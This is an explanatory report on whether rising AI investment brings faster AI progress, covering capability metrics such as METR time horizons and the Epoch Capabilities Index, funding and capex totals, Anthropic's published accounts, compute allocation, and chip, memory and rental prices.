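# Investment growth in AI and whether more funding brings faster breakthroughs

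## What counts as AI investment and what counts as a breakthrough

Investment in artificial intelligence (AI) is the money that companies, investors and governments put into developing, running and selling AI systems. Its best-known recipients are frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. AI investment has grown several-fold in a few years, and many people infer from this growth that advances in AI, and in the sciences that use it, will come faster. That inference may be right, but it does not distinguish between several kinds of money, several kinds of advance and two different claims about speed.

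"AI investment" can mean at least four sums. Private investment is the venture capital and private equity that AI companies raise. Totals for all corporate deals are larger because they also include deals such as mergers and acquisitions. Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. Research spending pays for the people and computing time that go into new models. These sums overlap. If a fund puts $10 billion into a lab, the lab spends it on computing time from a cloud company, and the cloud company spends it on chips, then private investment, research spending and capex add up to $30 billion, although only $10 billion entered the industry.

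How much research a budget buys also depends on input prices. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures the growth of research effort as the growth of research spending minus the growth of input prices. If a lab triples its budget while chips and salaries become 20% more expensive, it gets 2.5 times as much research effort.

### Two forms of the claim

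The strong form of the claim is that money sets the pace of progress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a version of it in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that "you can spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains".

The logarithm matters here. It means that each multiplication of resources adds the same amount of capability. If going from $10 million to $100 million adds one unit, then going from $100 million to $1 billion adds one more, and the unit after that costs a further $9 billion. So even the strong form implies steeply diminishing returns per dollar. Altman's case for paying anyway rests on a separate observation, that the social and economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. He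 concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future. (He also runs a company that needs the investment.)

The weak form is that money is necessary but not sufficient. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, states it in terms of the two main things that a lab buys. Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them; computers run the tests. Researchers without computers cannot find out which ideas work, and computers without researchers have nothing worth running. Tadepalli borrows a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

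software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If either input is zero, there is no progress. Doubling computing alone raises progress by about 37%, while doubling both inputs doubles it.

Money buys both inputs, so something close to the strong form would hold for a lab that could always hire people and find chips. Which of the two is right therefore depends on whether some input runs short that money cannot readily buy more of. The candidates Cunningham and colleagues list are human researchers, good data, and computing power for training, experiments and running AI research assistants.

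### From money to results

Money reaches a breakthrough, if it does, through four links:

1. Money buys chips, electricity and the time of researchers.
2. Chips and researchers make larger training runs possible and produce better algorithms.
3. Larger runs and better algorithms yield more capable models.
4. People use capable models to make discoveries, and firms, laboratories and clinics put them to work.

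There is also a loop back to the start, since capable models bring in revenue and attract investors, who finance more chips.

Compute means the computing power used to train, test or run AI models. Capacity can be measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100, a chip for AI data centres. A thousand H100s working for ten days do as much computing as ten thousand working for one day, which is 10,000 chip-days.

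Training means fitting a model to data, or to rewards for good answers. A training run that uses 10,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days takes 900,000 chip-days, and the developer pays for them once, however many people later use the model. Inference means running the finished model, and its cost recurs with every use. Altman put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours in June 2025; at that rate, a billion queries take 340 megawatt-hours. Labs also run inference for their own research, for instance when AI agents write the code for an experiment. The experiments use what researchers call experimental compute, meaning computing for trials that do not directly produce a released model.

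Economists measure how strongly an input affects an output by its elasticity, the percentage change in the output when that input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. In Greenblatt's formula, the elasticity of software progress with respect to research compute is 0.45, so 1% more compute brings 0.45% more progress.

When one effect leads to another, their elasticities multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% more money buys 0.8% more compute, 1% more compute raises capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability yields 0.5% more discoveries. Then 1% more money yields 0.2% more discoveries (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). One small elasticity is enough to make the overall response small, even if the others are large. Elasticities can also change. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the response to one input can fall when the inputs that complement it do not keep up.

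### Three senses of "breakthrough"

People use "breakthrough" for a new model that does markedly more than its predecessors, for a discovery made with AI, such as a proof or a new material, and for a new application that works in practice, such as a tool that a hospital comes to rely on. Discussions of investment easily mix these meanings. In a September 2025 post, Altman wrote that with 10 gigawatts of compute AI could perhaps work out how to cure cancer, which would be a discovery, or provide customised tutoring to every student on earth, which would be an application. He goes directly from an amount of computing power to both results, skipping several steps that could each fail.

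A jump in one AI capability need not carry over to others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output, and show that narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones doing so. There is some evidence of such a gap. Reinforcement learning, which trains models with rewards, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests in which models had to design new AI evaluations for researchers at METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

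Discoveries come at uneven intervals, even though AI capability may improve smoothly. If a problem can be solved only by a model with a certain level of ability, models can improve steadily for years before one solves it. Several problems that require similar ability could be solved within a few months of each other, and this would not show that capability had started to improve faster.

### Measuring capability

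Discoveries and applications can be counted, at least roughly, but capability has no natural unit, and its two most widely cited measures work quite differently.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a paper from METR, introduced the time horizon, which measures an AI model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR records how long their successful attempts take, or uses an expert's estimate where there is no reliable timing. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human working time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5.

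METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 50% time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can work by itself, as readers often assume. Models usually finish several times faster than people do. The figure also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of success on every task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

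The measure uses self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success, which most paid work lacks, and METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of a program scoring it. Ramez Naam's essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than the charts imply, and that the gap is widening. The estimates are also noisy at the top of the range. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. By May 2026 METR was warning that its task set gave unreliable results above 16 hours. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

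The same multiple of the time horizon can also represent different gains. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking about 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rises steadily with task length. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

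The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes another route and combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes it, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100%. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model two units above it scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once, which in the paper meant 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap, the index can compare models that never took the same test.

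The scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is arbitrary. GPT-5 scored about 2.65 in the original paper, but Epoch AI has since rescaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Any estimate of the elasticity of capability depends on the scale used. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that capability has an elasticity of about 6.5 to training compute, defining capability as the exponential of the ECI. If they had used the index itself, the same data would give an elasticity of about 0.04 for a model scoring 150.

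A single number also can't show what a model specialises in. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Developers can also inflate their models' scores by training them towards particular benchmarks.

### Progress and faster progress

The claim that more funding brings progress is separate from the claim that it brings faster progress, as Altman's logarithm shows. If each tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of capability, then tripling the resources behind the best model every year adds 0.48 units a year. Spending rises ever faster, but the pace of progress stays the same. To double that pace, resources would have to grow ninefold a year. If resources stopped growing, capability could rise only through better use of them.

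Budgets may have to grow just to keep progress steady. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from industries as different as agriculture and semiconductors that steady technological growth takes an ever larger research effort, because ideas become harder to find. In such a field, extra funding could matter enormously by preventing a slowdown, even if it caused no acceleration.

Finding higher capability where spending is higher, other things being equal, would support the modest claim that more funding produces more capable AI. The claim that more funding speeds up progress requires evidence that capability growth has accelerated, measured on a scale where each unit represents the same amount of improvement, and a reason to attribute that acceleration to funding.

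Whether progress looks like a breakthrough depends partly on the scale used to measure it. When Epoch AI launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would then be four doublings, or a sixteenfold rise. The same models can therefore show steady progress on the ECI and exponential growth in time horizon. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that if hours of time horizon were the true unit, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all earlier AI progress combined.

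Epoch AI holds that a change in the ECI's slope indicates faster or slower progress. The essay objects that people design new benchmarks to separate the current models, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the models. Statistical methods can distinguish the two only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. The objection is persuasive for small changes in slope but less so for a large change that appears on many tests, though both of the main measures depend on broadly the same kind of test.

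Kwa and colleagues first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, which is a little over threefold growth a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* later put growth at about tenfold a year. It linked the faster pace to reinforcement learning and predicted that growth would slow once that method took up a sizable share of compute. If so, spending more on a new method that started from a small base produced a temporary speedup.

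The best-documented recent evidence of acceleration comes from one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's research over 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Some acceleration therefore looks likely, though it is less certain that the rate doubled.

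The cause of the acceleration is in dispute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it as of October 2026. Tadepalli objects that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Once he accounts for that extra compute, the share due to AI falls below half. On his account, much of the acceleration came from spending on research rather than on bigger training runs. Outsiders cannot easily check either account, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures that track a lab's research spending over time.

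## How much money goes into AI and how much of it pays for research

No public data series tracks what AI labs spend on research, so anyone who wants that figure has to estimate it from the published totals for funding, takeovers and capital spending, of which research is a small part.

### Investment since 2013

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, puts worldwide corporate investment in AI at $581.7 billion in 2025. The figure combines private investment, mergers and acquisitions, purchases of minority stakes, and public share offerings.

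| Year | Corporate AI investment ($ billion) | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 14.6 | – |
| 2014 | 19.0 | +31% |
| 2015 | 25.4 | +34% |
| 2016 | 33.8 | +33% |
| 2017 | 53.7 | +59% |
| 2018 | 79.6 | +48% |
| 2019 | 103.3 | +30% |
| 2020 | 221.9 | +115% |
| 2021 | 360.7 | +63% |
| 2022 | 253.3 | −30% |
| 2023 | 201.0 | −21% |
| 2024 | 253.0 | +26% |
| 2025 | 581.7 | +130% |

Investment grew by an average of 36% a year over the whole period, but few years came near that average. The 130% jump in 2025 started from a low base, since investment in 2024 was still 30% below its 2021 peak. From 2021 to 2025, investment grew by about 13% a year.

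The slump in AI investment in 2022 and 2023 shows why the total should not be read as a research budget. More than half of the decline came from mergers and acquisitions, which fell from $175.4 billion in 2021 to $82.3 billion in 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT and then GPT-4 during those two years, and there is no obvious reason why fewer takeovers of AI companies should have stopped a lab from training a much better model.

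Private investment is a closer measure of new money going to AI companies. It reached $344.7 billion in 2025, up 127.5%, and nearly half went to companies working on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Stanford HAI's figure covers only AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013, and it leaves out government-backed funds, which matter most in China.

Other trackers report much lower totals for the same year. The OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) counts $258.7 billion of venture capital for AI firms. *State of AI 2025* (2026), from the start-up tracker CB Insights, reports that developers of large language models raised $93.1 billion, or 41% of AI funding, which implies a total of about $227 billion. The highest of these three totals is one and a half times the lowest. They differ partly because the trackers include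 different kinds of deal, and presumably also because they define AI firms differently. A growth rate is therefore meaningful only if its start and end figures come from the same tracker.

### Venture funding in 2026

AI companies raised $495.5 billion from January to September 2026, according to the most recent CB Insights count, reported in the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд*, 2026). That is 2.8 times as much as in the same months of 2025 and more than twice CB Insights' total for all of 2025. The number of deals fell by 21%, to about 8,200.

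Funding fell each quarter over the first three quarters of 2026, though. CB Insights' *AIming high* (2026) reports $237.6 billion for the first quarter and $149.5 billion for the second, and Kommersant gives $103.3 billion for the third. AI funding therefore nearly tripled or more than halved, depending on the periods compared.

Most of this volatility comes from a few very large deals. Anthropic's $50 billion round made up a third of all AI funding in the second quarter, so a delay of a few weeks would have changed the figures for two quarters. In that quarter, rounds of $100 million or more were 6% of AI deals but brought in 89% of the money, leaving $17 billion for the rest.

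AI investment was already this concentrated in 2025. The OECD found that deals above $100 million made up about 73% of the value of AI venture investment, and deals above $1 billion about half. Of the roughly 5,500 private rounds Stanford HAI counted, 28 were above $1 billion, up from 15 a year earlier. The average round in its data grew by 46%, to $66.5 million, but four in five rounds were still below $50 million.

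OpenAI raised $132 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and Anthropic $95 billion, which together made up about a third of the world's venture funding and 46% of the AI total. The median round across all industries rose only slightly, from $3 million in 2025 to $3.4 million, according to Kommersant. National Law Review, using data from a different tracker, Crunchbase, reports similar concentration in the third quarter, when 27 companies raised about a third of the world's venture capital.

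Nearly half of AI venture funding goes to companies that train frontier models. Because the money is this concentrated, the venture total is a better guide to frontier research than it would otherwise be, but a poor guide to how many different research ideas get funding.

### Capital expenditure, checked against company accounts

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft spend more on data centres and chips than anyone else. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the spending forecasts they give investors. In January 2026 the four expected to spend at least $640 billion that year, and by October they expected to spend $720 to $740 billion. They had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. In 2025 they spent $416 billion, up from $251 billion in 2024, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* (Platformonomics).

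| Company | Capex in 2025 ($ billion) | Guidance for 2026, as of October ($ billion) | Implied growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 134.7 | 220 | 63% |
| Alphabet | 91.5 | 195–205 | 113–124% |
| Meta | 72.2 | 135–145 | 87–101% |
| Microsoft | 118 | 170 | 44% |
| Total | 416 | 720–740 | 73–78% |

The growth rates are approximate because the companies define capex differently, mainly in how they treat finance leases. Under a finance lease, a company pays for servers over their useful life instead of buying them outright. *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022*, from Compare the Cloud, puts Microsoft's 2025 capex at $83.1 billion, while the table has $118 billion. Finance leases worth $29 billion account for most of the gap.

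Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* avoids this problem by applying one definition to the regulatory filings of the same four companies and Oracle. By that definition, the five companies spent nearly $500 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that their capex grew by 72% a year between mid-2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%. If that trend held, they would spend $770 billion in 2026, and the October guidance suggests they are roughly on course.

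Stanford HAI's widely read claim that Google reported more than $150 billion of capex in 2025 does not match the company's accounts. Alphabet's cash-flow statement, which edgar.tools reproduces, shows that it spent $91.4 billion on property and equipment that year, up from $52.5 billion in 2024. Leases do not explain the difference, because Platformonomics includes them for the other three companies and finds none to add for Google. Someone may have mixed up the years, since Fortune (2026) reports that Alphabet told investors in February to expect $175 to $185 billion in 2026. Google's capex therefore rose by 74% in 2025, whereas the wrong figure would imply that it almost tripled.

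Even correct capex figures include spending on more than AI. Amazon spent about $38 billion of its 2025 capex outside its cloud business, largely on warehouses and delivery. Google's data centres also run Search and YouTube. None of the companies discloses what share goes to AI, although all say AI drives the growth.

Capex totals also miss some AI spending. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes deals in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. The first deal raised $35 billion. These chips don't appear in the accounts of any of the four companies.

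### Why the totals must not be added

The $582 billion of corporate investment in 2025 can't be meaningfully added to the $416 billion of capex, although the total would be almost exactly a trillion dollars.

Much corporate investment pays for no new activity. When one company buys another, the money goes to the previous owners, and the purchase itself adds no researchers or chips. According to S&P Global (2026), the rocket company SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI for $250 billion in 2026. That is more than the $214 billion that Stanford HAI counted for all AI mergers and acquisitions in 2025. A merger can still help research, for instance if the buyer can pay for data centres that the acquired company couldn't afford, but the benefit then comes from the later spending.

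The same new dollars can be counted in several totals. Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and Amazon about $18 billion, and both have promised more. Anthropic has in turn committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. Google and Amazon therefore get some of their investment back as payment for computing, and it is counted again as capex if they spend it on chips. In its filing, Anthropic calls the cloud companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors".

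Totals for announced deals are even more misleading, because they combine many years of spending into one number. By November 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase and lease contracts worth about $895 billion, almost all for compute. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that only $69.8 billion of this is due in the twelve months after September, and about half by the end of 2030. Comparing the full $895 billion with a single year of Google's or Amazon's capex would wrongly suggest that Anthropic was about to spend it all.

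The useful figure for judging whether money speeds up research is what labs actually spend on compute and people each year. Until late 2026, outsiders had to piece it together from leaks.

### What Anthropic's accounts reveal

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale, and it added third-quarter results a week later. These are the most detailed public accounts of a company whose main business is frontier AI. Tom's Hardware used them in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* to estimate how Anthropic divides its computing.

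| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Anthropic manages its computing as one shared pool and does not publish a split, so Tom's Hardware calculated the second-to-last line by subtracting the cost of serving customers and an estimate for free users from the total. The result is a lower bound. It also includes Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude, some of which is unrelated to research. Much of that use surely is related, though, since Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

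Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use grew about fivefold in a year, while its total compute bill grew less than fourfold. Customers did not take up a larger share of the chips, even though revenue grew fourteenfold over the same period, because serving them became cheaper and the supply of compute was limited. Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded the compute it had. By using some of its chips for research, the company therefore chose to forgo revenue it could have earned at once.

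Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026 were about $17 billion (revenue of $16.3 billion plus an operating loss of $0.7 billion). At least 35% of this paid for the computing used in training, research and internal work. Research spending also includes researchers' salaries, which are not part of that 35%. The remaining costs include serving customers and the fees Anthropic pays cloud companies for reselling Claude.

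In the third quarter, the compute bill rose to almost $10 billion, more than in the first half of the year. CNN Chile reports that $5 billion of it went to capacity rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts. So some of the growth in spending reflects higher prices rather than more computing.

### Money raised is not money spent

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors by the end of September 2026 and still held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its spending on building and running its models since 2021 had therefore exceeded what customers paid by about $9 billion, or 7% of the money raised. Understanding AI notes that at the end of June only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves.

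Anthropic raised $95 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 19% of all AI venture funding in that period, and held more than that amount at the end of it. In effect, almost a fifth of a record year's funding had not yet been spent on chips or researchers.

Anthropic's reserve grew again in November. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* reports a public share sale of $81.3 billion and a private placement of $26 billion with Google, Nvidia and other suppliers. Roughly $2 billion of the public sale went to the founders for their own shares, and the company received the remaining $105 billion or so from the two sales. At its third-quarter rate of spending, Anthropic could pay for almost six years of compute from its September reserve and the new money, even with no revenue from customers.

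Anthropic does not intend to spend at that rate. Its contracts due within a year total about seven times the third-quarter compute bill, and it buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it is needed. Investors' money lets it sign those contracts. So if 2026 funding produces better models, most of the effect should appear in 2027 or later, and comparing funding with progress in the same year could easily miss it.

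OpenAI has spent its funding faster. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts showing that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13.1 billion, and that close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

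Put together, these figures give a rough idea of how the leading labs' spending compares with the headline totals. The newsletter thezvi quotes a compute bill of $7.3 billion for Anthropic in 2025, so the two labs spent about $23 billion between them. This equals 4% of that year's corporate AI investment, or 6% of the four big companies' capex. (The comparison with capex is loose, because a lab rents chips by the year, while a cloud company pays up front for servers that last about six.)

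In 2026 the labs' compute spending is growing much faster than capex, which is growing by about 75%. If OpenAI keeps to its plan and Anthropic spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, the two will spend nearly $80 billion on compute, more than three times as much as in 2025.

### Experiments and final training runs

Only part of a lab's research compute goes into the models that people use. Before the large training run that produces a released model, a lab uses smaller models to test ideas such as a different mix of data, a change to the network's design, or a new way of giving rewards. Many of these tests fail. Labs also train models they never release and use existing models to produce training data.

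Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and training and about $2 billion to inference. Most of the $5 billion paid for experiments and other development work rather than the final training runs of released models. In 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu, also writing for Epoch AI, reached the same conclusion about final runs. These are outside estimates, since labs do not publish the split. The line between experiments and final runs is also blurred, because a large trial may become a released model if it goes well or be counted as an experiment if it disappoints.

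If You's proportions still held in 2025, research and training took about $11 billion of OpenAI's $16 billion. Judging by its half-year figures, Anthropic spent at least $3.7 billion on its own research that year. Together, that is about $15 billion, less than 3% of total corporate investment for 2025. Including the research budgets of Google, Meta and xAI, as well as salaries at all five companies, would raise this figure, but even if it tripled, most of the corporate total would still be unrelated to frontier research.

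Because most research compute goes to experiments, the cost of the final training run understates the cost of developing a better model. People often quote the final run's cost because outsiders can estimate it from the model's size and the amount of data. If that run uses a fifth of the research compute, developing the model costs five times as much. A lab with this split could also cut back on experiments and train a model with several times more compute without raising more money. It would lose some of the ideas that make later models cheaper to train, so this could work only for a while.

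### How much of the world's AI compute goes to frontier research

Google's and Meta's spending figures do not separate AI research from their other activities, so Epoch AI looked at chips instead. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. New chips take time to install, so about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation if the delay was three months, or about 12 million if it was six.

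OpenAI says the data centres it rents had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Given the chips it probably used, 1.9 gigawatts corresponds to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic probably had a million or more, and xAI probably had 600,000 to 700,000. Together the three labs had fewer than 4 million, or 20% to 30% of the world's total in operation.

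The figures for Google and Meta are much less certain. The two companies own about a third of the world's AI compute, but Google rents much of its share to cloud customers, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and ads its users see. As a first guess, Epoch AI assigns half of each company's chips to its frontier lab, which adds about 15% of the world total to the labs' share. The five labs therefore probably used less than half of the AI compute in operation. The rest presumably went to smaller developers, openly available models, and systems for images, biology, robotics and recommendations.

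Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. We can infer from a rise in these companies' capital spending that more chips exist, but not who is using them or whether they are used for research.

The labs also use some of their compute to serve users. If all five devoted two thirds of their compute to research and training, as Anthropic did in early 2026, frontier research would use less than a third of the world's AI compute, and final training runs would use less than a sixth. Other labs may divide their compute quite differently, especially Google, because its models are in products with billions of users.

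The leading labs can increase their computing power faster than the world's total AI compute grows because they still hold a small share of it. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. This difference can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. From then on, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's stock of chips. For that stock to grow fourfold a year, companies would have to more than double their capital spending annually, from a level already approaching $1 trillion.

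## From money to chips, electricity and researchers

Doubling a research budget doubles the research it pays for only if chips, electricity and researchers cost the same as before. The identity for research effort as a whole also holds for each input separately:

growth in real inputs = growth in spending − growth in input prices

Subtracting price growth from spending growth is exact for logarithmic growth rates and roughly right for small percentages. For growth as fast as AI's, it is simpler to divide the multiple by which spending grew by the multiple by which prices rose.

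Outsiders can't tell from a company's chip spending alone how much computing power it has bought, because prices change. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, so each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power as the year before. At that rate, a company that increases its chip spending by 70% in a year gets 1.7 × 1.3, or about 2.2 times as much computing power. If prices rise by 30% instead, it gets 1.7 ÷ 1.3, or about 1.3 times as much.

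Both multiples refer to new purchases. Chips last for years, so the total in use changes less abruptly. The tripling of the world's AI compute in 2025 means that companies added two units for every one they had at the start. If they add 2.2 times as much in the following year, the stock grows 2.5-fold. If they add only 1.3 times as much, it still grows 1.9-fold, and with no growth in purchases at all it grows by two thirds. (These sums ignore chips that wear out.)

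Microsoft has given a rare official estimate of how much higher prices add to its spending. On its April 2026 earnings call, it forecast capital expenditure of about $190 billion for the calendar year and attributed roughly $25 billion of that to higher component prices. At the old prices, the same equipment would have cost about $165 billion. Spending was set to grow 61% from $118 billion in 2025, but the amount of equipment bought would grow only 40%.

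The mix of purchases also matters, because a data center building adds no computing capacity until it is filled with chips. UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*, a Taiwanese news report, puts Microsoft's capital expenditure for July to September 2026 about 30% above its level a year earlier, with the share spent on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, rising from 50% to 75%. Spending on that equipment therefore nearly doubled. A similar shift elsewhere may help explain why newly installed AI compute grew 2.7-fold worldwide in 2025, although 70% more spending and 30% better chips would produce only 2.2-fold growth.

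### Chips, packaging and memory

An AI chip has three components that have been hard to get. Logic dies are the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that supply the logic with data quickly. Advanced packaging joins the two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes the leading packaging process, CoWoS, in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC sets logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon with denser wiring than conventional packaging allows.

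In March 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) had used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. A chip designer that wants more logic dies can outbid the makers of phones and laptops. For packaging and HBM there were almost no other buyers left to outbid, so AI chip production could rise only as fast as factories added capacity. Epoch AI inferred the sales volumes behind these estimates from company revenues, but errors in that step could hardly account for the difference between 12% and 90%.

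TSMC's packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in two years. It could process 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Memory became the larger problem. Epoch AI finds that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%. Some of that shift may reflect chips that carry more memory, not just higher memory prices.

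Memory prices jumped in early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that contract prices for two common types were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their own prices by more than the parts had risen, and some data-centre operators delayed or abandoned installations because the returns no longer looked good enough. High prices therefore held supply back for a time. SemiAnalysis also reports that TSMC's newest logic production had become tight, so AI chip designers may no longer have the slack they had in 2025.

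Most frontier labs rent at least some of their chips, and rental prices rose too. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about one-year H100 rental contracts. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* lists rental price changes since January 2026 for several Nvidia chips, using data that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks the prices that 75 providers advertise.

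| Chips and measure | Period | Change in hourly price |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | October 2025 to March 2026 | $1.70 to $2.35 (+38%) |
| H100 (Asianet Newsable) | January to October 2026 | +35% |
| B200, a newer chip (Asianet Newsable) | January to October 2026 | +120% |
| H200 (Asianet Newsable) | January to October 2026 | +160% |
| Chips released since 2024, advertised median (Sarı) | October 2024 to November 2026 | $2.12 to $5.45 (+157%) |
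| Chips released 2020 to 2023, advertised median (Sarı) | October 2024 to November 2026 | $1.35 to $1.60 (+19%) |
| Older chips, advertised median (Sarı) | October 2024 to November 2026 | $1.77 to $1.06 (−40%) |

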